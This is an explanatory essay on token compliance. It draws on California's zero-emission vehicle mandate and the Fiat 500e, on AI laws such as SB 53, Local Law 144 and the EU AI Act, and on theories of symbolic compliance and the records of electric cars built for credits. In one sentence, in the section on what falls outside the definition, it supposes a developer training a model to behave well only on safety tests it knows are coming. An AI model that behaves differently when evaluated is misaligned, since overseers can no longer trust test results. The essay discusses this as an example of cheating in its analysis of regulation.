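# Token compliance: what minimal responses to mandates show about safety rules, from California's electric cars to AI

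## What token compliance means and which rules are at issue

The Fiat 500e was a small electric car that Chrysler, by then controlled by Italy's Fiat, launched in 2013. Its maker sold it only in California at first, and from 2014 in Oregon as well. It had a tested range of 87 miles and a list price of $32,650, according to *2015 Fiat 500e Arrives in Oregon* (2014), a press release from Stellantis, the company that Fiat Chrysler later became. A Californian who collected every credit and rebate could pay as little as $20,600. The petrol version started at almost $17,300, according to Fox Business' *Fiat Chrysler CEO*.

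It seems to have been a decent car. Motoring journalists in the Northwest named it their top electric vehicle two years in a row, and the company reported high demand in California. But in May 2014 Fiat Chrysler's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, told an audience in Washington that he hoped they would not buy one, because each sale cost him $14,000. "I will make it available, which is my requirement," he said, according to the Brookings Institution (2014) transcript. He added that he would sell only as many as he had to.

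The requirement was California's zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate, which the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, adopted in 1990. According to the timeline in the board's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*, the first quotas were 2% of the vehicles that large carmakers produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The board changed those quotas several times before the 500e went on sale. By then carmakers met the mandate with ZEV credits, which a car earned according to its electric range and which a company could save, sell or buy. A company that ends up short of credits faces a civil penalty, which the California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 43211* caps at $5,000 per missing credit, adjusted for inflation. Other states may copy the rule, and nine, including Oregon, had done so when the board wrote its overview, *The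 Zero Emission Vehicle (ZEV) Regulation*.

Token compliance means meeting the wording of a rule at the lowest cost while doing little for its purpose. The best-known case is the compliance car, an electric car made in small numbers and sold mainly in regulated states to earn the credits a mandate requires. A token product can still be well made and expensive for its maker. If Marchionne's figure is right, Fiat lost a great deal on every 500e and limited the total loss by limiting the number of cars. The 500e was a token because Fiat meant to sell so few, when the mandate's purpose was to get clean cars into ordinary use.

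### What falls outside the definition

Token compliance is usually lawful. A carmaker that builds just enough cars to earn its required credits has obeyed the rule, whatever its chief executive says about them in public. Falling short of credits is a violation the state can fine, even if the company chose the fine because it was cheaper than building the cars. But the wording of a rule can be vague, and a company that aims for the bare minimum may learn that it fell short once a court or regulator settles what the words mean.

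The mandate does not apply to carmakers that sell 4,500 or fewer vehicles a year, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Zero Emission Vehicle (ZEV) Production Requirements*, a page from the US Department of Energy. If such a company builds no electric cars, it is neither complying nor violating. Some firms may deliberately stay under a threshold like this one, which can defeat a rule's purpose as thoroughly as token compliance can. To detect this, one would examine the firm's size rather than the quality of what it filed.

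Token compliance also differs from cheating on a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up while the test ran, so the results misrepresented how much the cars polluted on the road. The 500e credits involved no such deception, since they stood for real electric cars with real owners. An AI developer would be cheating as Volkswagen did if it trained a model to behave well only on safety tests the developer knew were coming. Running one easy test and reporting the result accurately would be closer to Fiat's case.

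Token compliance is hardest to distinguish from full compliance that costs very little. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, satisfies the mandate without trying and has credits left over to sell, yet it fully serves the mandate's purpose. A low cost is therefore not enough to show that compliance is token. That also depends on whether the purpose went unserved, which is much harder to measure.

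### The rules

The ZEV mandate is binding, but its legal standing has become uncertain. In 2025 the federal government moved to revoke the permission California needs to enforce the newest version, which covers model years 2026 to 2035. The state calls the move illegal and is fighting it in court. The California Air Resources Board's *CARB approves permanent adoption of Emergency Vehicle Emissions Regulation* (2026) confirms that the board's earlier vehicle rules stay in place and that carmakers may follow the newer ones voluntarily. The federal government also tried to repeal the permissions for some of the earlier rules, but a judge temporarily blocked that effort, according to DieselNet's *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers* (2026).

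The other rules concern AI. New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It binds employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to assess candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says that an independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc, a site that republishes city legislation. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year of it could in principle cost about $546,000.

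Two sets of promises are voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to test new models for security risks before release, with outside experts involved, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on the models' capabilities and limits. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The July text applied its model-specific promises only to systems more powerful than any then on the market. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further on one point. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document saying how it would test its most capable models for severe risks and what it would do about the results, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Neither set carries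 a penalty, and ignoring these promises is not in itself illegal, but a company can follow their wording without serving their purpose just as easily as it can with a law.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models usable for many tasks, since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary,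 but providers that decline must still comply with the Act.

California's main AI safety law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the most demands on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They can use a system card, the report companies already tend to release with a model, if it contains the required information. Developers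 of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Critics have already alleged breaches of the law, which the attorney general enforces. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

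AB 2013, another California law in force since January 2026, is broader and vaguer. It covers anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whatever the company's size, and applies to systems released since January 2022. The California Legislature, when it passed SB 53, summarised AB 2013 as requiring developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" that addresses listed points, such as where the datasets came from and whether they include copyrighted or personal material, but the law does not specify how much detail is enough. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to go through the state's general law on unfair competition.

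### What the rules count and what they are for

Nearly everything on this list is a duty to produce something that an official can count or read, as a means to some further purpose. In its overview, the California Air Resources Board said the ZEV mandate was meant to help meet the state's long-term goals for cutting emissions by requiring carmakers to offer specific numbers of very clean cars. The requirement was set in credits, however, rather than cars. For 2025 it was 22% in credits, which the board expected to yield plug-in hybrids and zero-emission vehicles amounting to about 8% of new sales.

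Local Law 144 shows the gap most plainly. The core of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool passes 40% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The ratio for women is 0.5, a bad result by ordinary standards. An employer that publishes this figure, gives the required notices and keeps using the tool has complied, because the law requires no particular action on the results, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms. Other laws forbid discrimination, and the department refers complaints about it to the city's human rights commission, but a complainant there has to make a separate case.

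The legislators drew this distinction in SB 53's findings. They gave transparency as their aim and conceded that safety would also depend on how much "due care" developers took in building and releasing their models. The law does regulate conduct to some extent, since a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. But the company writes that framework. The law lists ten matters on which the company must describe its approach, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but lets it decide how cautious to be, so a company that makes few precise commitments has fewer it can be caught breaking.

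Legislatures accept this partly because outputs can be checked. The air board can count a company's credits every year, but nobody can measure how much of a change in Los Angeles smog is due to one manufacturer. Regulators also know less about the technology than the firms do and expect it to change. New York's department set no requirements for the test data in a bias audit, to leave room for flexibility in what it called a "rapidly developing field". Politics is another reason. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier carried a more demanding AI bill through the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) interprets SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through disclosure.

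Marchionne wanted a rule closer to the mandate's purpose. He urged the Department of Energy to set a target for mileage and carbon dioxide and let carmakers choose the mix of technologies to meet it. This is feasible for cars because grams of carbon dioxide per mile can be measured. It would be much harder for AI because there is no agreed unit for measuring safety.

A document can also serve a rule's purpose directly, rather than standing in for something else. Transparency was one of SB 53's stated aims, so a published framework serves part of the law's purpose just by being public and informative. Whether a thin framework counts as token compliance depends on how much readers were supposed to learn from it, and people will disagree about that. The ZEV mandate raises a milder version of this problem. Someone who thinks the mandate was meant to clean the air right away will give a little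 credit for each 500e, while someone who thinks it was meant to build a mass market will give almost none for a car its maker hoped not to sell.

### Judging without knowing intent

Marchionne's remark is unusual evidence because executives seldom announce that they are doing the minimum. Four months later, his company presented the Oregon launch as a chance for more customers in an "environmentally minded state" to enjoy the car. Someone who read only the press release could not have told whether the company was reluctant or was cautiously trying out a new market. Sales figures would have helped, but Fox Business noted that the company did not publish them separately for the 500e. The remark also deserves some care, because Marchionne was answering a questioner from the Department of Energy, disliked the mandates, and had an obvious interest in making electric cars sound ruinous, and outsiders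 had no way to check the $14,000 figure.

For most companies no such remark exists, so the remaining evidence is what they did. Registration data can show where a car sold and whether it sold only in the regulated states. A search of an employer's website can show that it has not posted an audit, but the employer may not use a tool that needs one. Scoring a safety framework against a checklist measures the document, and the work behind it may be better or worse than the score suggests.

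A given number of electric cars cleans the air by the same amount whether the manufacturer was unwilling or unable to build more. But the reason matters a lot to whoever has to fix the rule, because a higher fine may persuade an unwilling company to build more cars, whereas a company that can't build them will just pay it.

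## Theory: why firms do the minimum and how it would show

Economists predicting how a company will respond to a rule usually start by assuming that the company cares only about cost. Under a quota set in credits, it can make the cars, buy spare credits from another company, or pay the penalty. It chooses whichever costs least.

### A carmaker's arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented. A carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year in a state with a 1.5% quota, so it needs 1,500 credits. Each electric car earns three credits, so 500 cars would be enough. The company loses $10,000 on every electric car and must spend another $1 million to set up production, however many it makes. The penalty is $5,000 per missing credit, and after paying it the company owes nothing more for that year. Nobody has credits to sell.

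Making 500 cars costs the company $6 million, which is $5 million in losses plus the $1 million. Making none costs $7.5 million in penalties, so the company makes the cars. Once production is running, each car up to number 500 loses $10,000 but saves $15,000 in penalties. Car 501 loses $10,000 and saves nothing, so the company stops at 500 even if customers are waiting. Raising the penalty to $50,000 per credit would give the company a much stronger reason to reach 500, but still no reason to build one more.

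Now suppose the state gives each electric car only one credit. The company would need 1,500 cars, at a cost of $16 million, so it would pay the $7.5 million instead and build no electric cars, even though the new rule looks stricter. This company switches from building to paying when a car earns fewer than about 2.3 credits.

Finally, if other companies offer credits at $3,500 each, the company can buy all 1,500 for $5.25 million. That costs less than paying the penalty or making 500 cars under the original three-credit rule.

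| Credits per car | Price of a credit | Make the cars | Buy credits | Pay the penalty | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None for sale | $6 million | n/a | $7.5 million | Make 500 cars |
| 1 | None for sale | $16 million | n/a | $7.5 million | Pay |
| 1 | $3,500 | $16 million | $5.25 million | $7.5 million | Buy |
| 3 | $3,500 | $6 million | $5.25 million | $7.5 million | Buy |

The last row is more complicated if the company can sell credits as well as buy them. Car 501 then earns credits worth $10,500, which is $500 more than the car loses. Making cars would leave the company better off than buying credits once it made more than 2,000 of them, four times what it needs. So a market in credits can give a company a reason to exceed its quota, provided that the loss per car stays the same and other carmakers still need credits. Buying credits doesn't necessarily defeat the rule's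 purpose, since another company had to make cars to earn them, though it may have done so years earlier.

In this model, even a company that is indifferent to electric cars would stop at 500, so token compliance doesn't require hostility to the rule. Real companies may have reasons to build more that the model leaves out. They may want to gain experience or prepare for a higher quota, and some managers care about clean air.

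### The same sum for a document

A missing credit shows up in an account, but a thin safety document may never attract a penalty, so the company has to weigh the fine by the chance of receiving it. This approach goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) treated enforcement as an economic problem in which the likelihood of punishment matters as well as its size. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain fine of $100.

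*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to India's data-protection law. A company complies if doing so costs less than the sum of the fine and the reputational loss, multiplied by the chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. The illustrative figures are 100 million rupees a year for compliance, a fine of 2.5 billion, a reputational loss of 1 billion and a 15% chance. Ignoring the law then costs an expected 525 million rupees, about five times as much as obeying it. Even a 3% chance would be enough to make the company comply. With fines that large, the regulator's ability to catch violators matters more than the size of the fine.

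A vague disclosure law makes doing the minimum more tempting, because the company can publish a thin document that may well be legal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vague safety document costs $50,000 and a substantive one costs $2 million, mostly for the testing it would have to describe. The regulator has a 5% chance of noticing the vague document and proving it inadequate, in which case the company pays a $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, and loses $10 million in business. The expected loss is $550,000, while the vague document saves the company $1.95 million. The chance of being caught would have to rise to about 18% before the substantive document became cheaper. If the company lost no business, the vague document would be cheaper even if punishment were certain, because the fine is smaller than the savings.

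That chance is hard to raise because, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out, the regulator bears the burden of proof and may have to judge a model from the outside, using a sample of its behaviour. A model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) adds a customer to the analysis. In its model, an AI vendor decides how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. Customers require a certain level of openness before they will buy. Any more openness costs the vendor money and helps enforcers find evidence against it, so the vendor provides exactly the level customers require.

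Its spending on prevention follows a separate formula:

e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

Here e is the amount of prevention, λF is the scale of the penalty, and k reflects how quickly prevention gets expensive. H is the vendor's exposure through its own openness and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is any further exposure from independent audits. A customer that would find it costly to switch vendors gains less from discovering a problem, so it monitors less, which lowers H and leads the vendor to do less to prevent harm.

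In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the social ideal is to eliminate it. Without independent audits, the chance is still 37% when switching is very costly and 27% when it is much cheaper. The vendor is equally open to inspection in both cases, so someone who checked only its paperwork would see no difference. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real market. Their term "proxy compliance" is broader than token compliance because it covers any vendor that meets the visible requirement but falls even slightly short of the social ideal.

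### Compliance for show

These models assume that a company knows exactly what it is doing, but sociologists have described something less deliberate. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that legitimacy explains why organisations have so many offices, policies and programmes with little connection to their daily work. Organisations adopt the structures that laws, professions and public opinion treat as proper, because those without them look negligent. For example, a No Smoking sign helps to protect a company from a charge of negligence whether or not anybody enforces it.

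But official structures often fit the work badly. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see while running the actual work separately. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid data that might embarrass them. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also prefer to take credentials at face value, because an inspection implies that somebody may not be acting in good faith.

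Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Judging AI safety seems more like judging a graduate than inspecting a car, so decoupling should be a more serious problem for safety frameworks than for electric cars. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) similarly proposes that more regulatory pressure on AI will produce more committees, audits and reports without a matching increase in control over AI systems. This hypothesis still needs to be tested.

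The sociologist Lauren Edelman brought law to the centre of this research by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Her 1992 article, as summarised in *Organizations and Law* from the podcast Talking About Organizations, argued that ambiguous wording, rules about procedure and weak enforcement left employers to decide what compliance meant. Employers created new offices and positions, and others tended to copy whatever survived a legal challenge. A 1999 article by Edelman and two colleagues examined how courts treated one of these inventions, the internal grievance procedure. Some judges came to accept such procedures as evidence that an employer had made a reasonable effort, however little discrimination they prevented. *Working Law* (Edelman 2016) also stressed the lack of clear outcome measures and the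 role of legal intermediaries. AB 2013 looks like a good candidate for this kind of symbolic response, because it leaves "high-level summary" undefined and has no penalty of its own.

Precise laws have a different weakness. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators about tax and company accounts. Some taxpayers pay willingly, some pay and complain, and some cheat. Others have their lawyers rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer applies, which McBarnet called creative compliance. When Britain proposed a sales tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company could reclaim the tax on the fuel, and it sold the institutions hot water, which was untaxed.

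Fiat simply sold a small number of real cars, the 500e. Some more creative schemes take an activity outside a rule altogether. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) looks for similar schemes under the EU AI Act, defining them as conduct that follows the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and pays off economically. The paper appeared shortly before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Because little behaviour was on record yet, it relied heavily on precedents from other areas of law.

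McBarnet found that rigid definitions and thresholds are especially easy to work around, while Edelman blamed ambiguity. These findings are compatible because a company can see exactly what the minimum is when a rule is precise and can choose its own when the rule is vague. A legislature that rewrites a rule to fix one problem may therefore create the other.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) considered what happens when the law rewards compliance structures themselves. Under federal sentencing guidelines from 1991, American courts could cut a convicted company's fine by up to 60% if it had an "effective" compliance programme. But courts find it hard to judge effectiveness, and the usual evidence for it, such as an ethics code, staff training and a way to report violations, is easy to imitate. A company can have all of these and carry on with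 profitable misconduct. Krawiec's argument implies that outsiders can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones on paper, because the law treats companies without these structures harshly and honest companies therefore have to adopt them too.

One could fit much of Meyer and Rowan's account into the cost model by counting legitimacy as part of reputation, but the two still lead to different predictions. A cost-minimising company should spend no more on paperwork than it has to, and companies with different costs should respond differently to the same rule. Meyer and Rowan would expect companies in one industry to have similar formal structures but very different practices. They would also not be surprised by an expensive safety department with no say over which products the company releases, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting.

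The accounts also differ on what a higher fine would do. In the cost model, a high enough fine leads a company to replace the vague document with the substantive one. Krawiec's reasoning suggests that the company might instead add more of what courts can easily see. The cost model also treats the rule's meaning as fixed, whereas Edelman's work shows that the meaning can shift towards what companies already do. If a court treats the first thin safety frameworks as normal, later ones can be just as thin and count as full compliance.

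### The case for doing only what the law says

Companies may owe nothing beyond the wording of a rule. A legislature that wants a 2% quota can write 2%, and a quota of 1.5% may be the most it could agree on. A company that guesses at the purpose and does more will bear costs that its rivals avoid. The purpose may also be hard to identify. The British government proposed that large businesses publish their tax strategies, including whether they tried to follow the spirit of the law. Dodwell (2015), writing in *Tax Adviser* magazine, called the phrase "spirit of the law" "a difficult concept".

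McBarnet wanted companies to respect the policy behind a law, but she took seriously the objections to enforcing that policy. If officials can punish conduct that the wording allows, people can't be sure in advance what the law forbids, and officials may use their power arbitrarily. Britain gave its accounting enforcement panel this kind of power in the 1990s. The panel could insist on a "true and fair view" of a company's finances even if the company had followed every specific rule. By 2001 it had never used the power against creative accounting, and its former chairman had described its powers as "draconian".

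This is a good argument against punishing token compliance but a weaker one against looking for it, since a legislature can hardly fix a rule without knowing how companies are meeting it. The argument is also weaker when companies helped to write the rule. American business groups lobbied hard for the sentencing discount that Krawiec criticised, and SB 53 leaves each large developer to write the framework it must follow.

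Another defence is that an empty structure may not stay empty. Meyer and Rowan denied that ceremony was fraudulent, arguing that people who publicly support an official structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. An AI company, for example, might hire a safety team mainly to satisfy a law, but the team might take its job seriously and cite the company's published policy when it objects to a release. But Meyer and Rowan gave no data on how often ceremony leads to real effort. Krawiec, who reviewed research on ethics codes, compliance programmes and diversity training, found little evidence that they reduced misconduct.

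### Signs an outsider can look for

If honest and dishonest companies have the same kinds of documents, an outsider has to look at something else to tell them apart. The theories suggest five signs of token compliance, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

A carmaker that only wants to satisfy the rule should build just enough cars to meet its quota, as the invented company does with 500. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a legal threshold bunching. Credits are a better measure than cars, because a company with credits saved from earlier years can build fewer cars and still comply. But a company might also end up at its quota because it planned its factory around that number years earlier, or because the regulator set the quota close to what buyers wanted. A long waiting list would count against the second explanation.

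Selling only in regulated states suggests token compliance, because a car sold anywhere else loses money without earning credits. But those states may also be the best places to start. The rebates that made the 500e so cheap in California would have attracted even a company eager to sell electric cars, as would good charging networks and mild winters. A company that is really testing the market should eventually try a state with similar conditions and no mandate.

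A document that is vague only about commitments that could cost the company money is more revealing than one that is vague throughout. A safety framework might describe the company's committees in detail but not say what test result would stop a release. The cost model predicts this omission, since a precise threshold could one day force the company to delay a product. But a company may also be vague because the details would help attackers or competitors, or because nobody knows where the threshold should be. The security explanation is more convincing if the company gives the details to the regulator in private, and less convincing if rivals with the same concerns publish theirs.

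Decoupling might also show up as a separate document for the regulator, worded differently from the policy that the company's engineers use. Lawyers have ordinary reasons to write one. A law may cover only some of the risks the company worries about, and a company that operates in several places may face laws with different requirements. The important questions are whether the two documents conflict and, if they do, which one staff follow. Outsiders can check for conflicts if both documents are public, but they will usually need someone inside the company to tell them which one staff follow.

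The last sign is retreat when the rule weakens. In the invented example, with three credits per car and none for sale, the company would not have started production if the penalty had been below $4,000 per credit. Once it has spent the $1 million on setup, it will continue until the penalty falls below about $3,333. A delay in retreating is weak evidence of sincerity, because the company may only be using equipment it has already paid for. Retreat isn't proof of insincerity either. A subsidy may have ended at the same time, or competitors may have put pressure on the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this competitive pressure among AI developers, who can revise their voluntary commitments on their own and have a commercial reason to follow when a rival lowers its standards. A company in that position may have meant its promises when it made them. Timing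 can help distinguish these cases, since a company under competitive pressure should retreat after its rivals do, even if the rule has not changed.

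## Sales and credit records: the electric cars built for California's mandate

California's ZEV mandate is old and well documented enough for some of these signs to be checked. The state publishes each carmaker's credit balance, and vehicle registrations show how many electric cars a company sold and where. But these figures mean little unless the reader knows what the mandate required at the time, and its requirements changed a great deal.

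### How 10% became 0.4%

The 1990 rule required 10% of a large carmaker's new vehicles in California to be zero-emission by 2003. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) weakened this requirement in steps, according to *California*, a history on the Transport Policy website. It first dropped the smaller quotas for the years before 2003. In 1998 it let very clean petrol cars earn partial credits. In 2001 it required only 2% to be true zero-emission vehicles, and let hybrids and other advanced cars supply another 2% and cleaner petrol cars the remaining 6%. A court then stopped the board from enforcing that version for model years 2003 and 2004, and the lawsuit ended only after the board amended the rule again.

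The petrol cars did have to be unusually clean. The California Code of Regulations' *Zero-Emission Vehicle Standards for 2009 Through 2017 Model Year Passenger Cars* set tight limits on exhaust emissions and fuel vapour, and required a warranty of 15 years or 150,000 miles. Each car that passed earned 0.2 credits, so in model years 2012 to 2014 a large carmaker could meet half of its 12% requirement if such cars made up 30% of its sales. These cars probably reduced smog, one of the mandate's purposes, but did little to bring electric cars to market.

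*Essays in Industrial Organization and Environmental Policy* (Pinter 2022), a Harvard doctoral dissertation, describes how carmakers earned credits between 2005 and 2008 from demonstration projects, neighbourhood vehicles (small electric vehicles for low-speed roads) and sales to fleets. Ordinary electric cars were not yet widely available, but the companies collected many more credits than they needed. Banked credits also gained value, because the board measured them in units tied to a pollution limit that it was tightening. A credit from 2005 was worth 1.4 credits from 2010.

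The board later closed most of this route. From 2009 to 2017 a neighbourhood vehicle earned only 0.3 credits, which could not count towards the part of the requirement reserved for zero-emission vehicles. Credits earned up to 2011 stopped counting towards that part in stages between 2012 and 2014. From 2015, a large carmaker had to sell new electric cars or buy credits from a company that had sold some.

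The reserved part was only 0.79% of a large carmaker's California sales in model years 2012 to 2014 and 3% in 2015 to 2017. These percentages were counted in credits, and most electric cars earned at least two, so the quota in actual cars was lower. Pinter puts it at between 0.4% and 1.5% of sales for 2009 to 2017. The lower figure is one twenty-fifth of what the board had originally planned for 2003.

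A carmaker could sometimes shrink its quota further by choosing which sales to count. It could use the current year's sales or its average sales from four to six years earlier, and switch methods every year. For model year 2014, the average covered 2008 to 2010, when a recession had cut car sales.

### The cars they built

An electric car's credits depended on how far it could go in a test that simulates city driving. The results are about 40% higher than the official range on American window stickers. From 2009 to 2017, a car earned two credits for going 50 miles on the test, 2.5 for 75 miles, three for 100 and four for 200.

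A very small production run was enough to earn the required credits. A company that sold 100,000 ordinary cars a year in California would have needed 790 credits in 2014, or 264 electric cars at three credits each. In 2015 it would have needed 3,000 credits, or 1,000 electric cars.

Six companies faced this quota: Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM), Honda, Nissan and Toyota. Nissan designed its electric car, the Leaf, from scratch. The other five each began this period by converting an existing petrol model to electric power. The table gives Pinter's figures for those six cars and for Tesla's Model S.

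| Model | First model year | US sales to the end of 2017 | Official range (miles) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Focus Electric | 2012 | 9,000 | 76–115 | Adapted from petrol car |
| Toyota RAV4 EV (second version) | 2012 | 2,000 | 103 | Adapted from petrol car |
| Fiat 500e (Chrysler group) | 2013 | 24,000 | 84–87 | Adapted from petrol car |
| Honda Fit EV | 2013 | 1,000 | 82 | Adapted from petrol car |
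| Chevrolet Spark EV (GM) | 2014 | 7,000 | 82 | Adapted from petrol car |
| Nissan Leaf | 2011 | 114,000 | 73–107 | Purpose-built |
| Tesla Model S | 2012 | 113,000 | 139–315 | Purpose-built |

The five adapted cars together sold about 43,000 units, well under half as many as the Leaf. Price doesn't explain much of the difference, since the Leaf and most of the adapted cars each cost a little over $30,000.

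Sales of the adapted cars were also more concentrated in states with the mandate. In a chapter written together, Pinter and Sarah Armitage compared all ten adapted models of this generation with the purpose-built ones. The ten states with the mandate accounted for 91% of the adapted cars' sales, against 54% for the purpose-built cars. One would expect this pattern if carmakers built the adapted cars mainly for credits.

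Even the cars that sold widely were concentrated in the ten states, at 54%, although those states have only a little over a quarter of the American population. Pinter points out that the ten states had denser charging networks and often paid buyers more generous incentives. The adapted cars should therefore be compared with the Leaf and the Teslas rather than with cars in general, which leaves a gap of 37 percentage points that the mandate or something else has to explain.

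The other five adapted models came from makers that did not yet face the quota for zero-emission vehicles: the Kia Soul, the Volkswagen e-Golf, Daimler's smart fortwo and Mercedes B-Class, and the Mitsubishi i-MiEV. Kia, Volkswagen and Daimler knew from 2012 that the quota would apply to them in 2018, and the credit accounts show them building up modest reserves beforehand. Mitsubishi did not face that prospect, and the mandate had not covered it since 2009. Its car sold about 2,000, the same as Toyota's. Mitsubishi could still have sold the credits, but a small adapted electric car does not prove that the mandate required its maker to build it.

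The timing is also ambiguous, because it could reflect either the mandate or falling battery prices. Most of these cars appeared between 2012 and 2015, just as the old credits were expiring and the quota was about to rise almost fourfold. Over the same years, lithium-ion batteries were becoming much cheaper, helped by demand from laptops and phones. The Leaf and the Model S arrived at about the same time as the adapted cars, which suggests that cheaper batteries were a large part of why electric cars appeared when they did, although they don't explain why Honda sold only 1,000.

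Eight of the ten adapted models would have had ranges between 100 and 200 miles on the city test. Every car in that band earned three credits, so a carmaker earned no extra credits by fitting a somewhat larger battery. Carmakers may have chosen these ranges because of the credit rule, but the Leaf was in the same band, and a battery large enough for 200 miles was still very expensive.

Tesla took advantage of the formula too. Until 2014, a car could earn extra credits if its maker showed that it could be refuelled quickly, even if owners never did so. Longer-range versions of the Model S qualified in 2012 and 2013 because of an experimental battery-swapping scheme. Fast refuelling could raise a car's credits from four to as many as seven. From model year 2015, the board required records of actual refuelling, with the date, address and vehicle identification number. Tesla was clearly serving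 the mandate's purpose, so using a generous clause is weak evidence that a company's compliance as a whole is token.

Sales figures can't show how many of these cars would have existed without the mandate. A company that sold 2,000 cars in California might otherwise have sold none, or the same 2,000. Pinter and Armitage needed an economic model of buyers and carmakers to estimate that number.

### What the cars cost

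Marchionne's $14,000 is the best-known estimate of what a carmaker lost on each compliance car, and he called the 500e a compliance car himself, according to InsideEVs' *Unpacking The Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate*. Companies that adapted petrol cars tended to tell reporters that doing so cost less upfront and let them build petrol and electric versions on the same production line. Both reasons would appeal to a company that wanted to sell as few electric cars as possible, but also to one that was unsure how many it could sell.

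Whether Fiat had reason to limit sales depends on what the $14,000 loss per car included. Pinter collected industry estimates that put the upfront cost of an adapted electric model at $100 million to $400 million, compared with about $1 billion for a purpose-built one. Spread over the 24,000 cars that Fiat sold by the end of 2017, the upfront cost of an adapted model comes to roughly $4,200 to $16,700 per car. If Marchionne's figure included a share of this money, which Fiat had already spent, selling more cars might have reduced the average loss. If he meant that each additional car cost $14,000 more to build and sell than it brought in, limiting sales made sense. His hope that nobody would buy one fits the second reading better.

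He may not have counted the credits either, which sold for about $1,500 to $3,500 each in this period. A 500e that earned three credits was therefore worth $4,500 to $10,500 to Fiat on top of its price, as long as Fiat could use or sell them.

The figure for Toyota's car is firmer, though it covers only part of the cost. Toyota agreed to pay Tesla $60 million to develop the motor, battery and related parts for the RAV4 EV. It sold about 2,000 of them, so development alone came to around $30,000 per car, against a list price of about $49,000. Toyota can't have expected to recover that money from 2,000 buyers, though it may have learned something useful from the project.

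### One sale, ten states

A carmaker that sold electric cars only in California could still satisfy the mandate in the other nine states. The travel provision let a zero-emission car sold in one regulated state count toward the quota in the others. It earned its full credits in California and a smaller number elsewhere, in proportion to the company's size in each state:

credits in another state = full credits × (company's ordinary car sales in that state ÷ its ordinary car sales in California)

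The example below uses invented sales figures, a 3% requirement and an electric car that earns three credits.

| State | Ordinary cars sold | Credits needed | Credits per electric car | Credits from 1,000 electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| New York | 60,000 | 1,800 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| Oregon | 10,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 300 |

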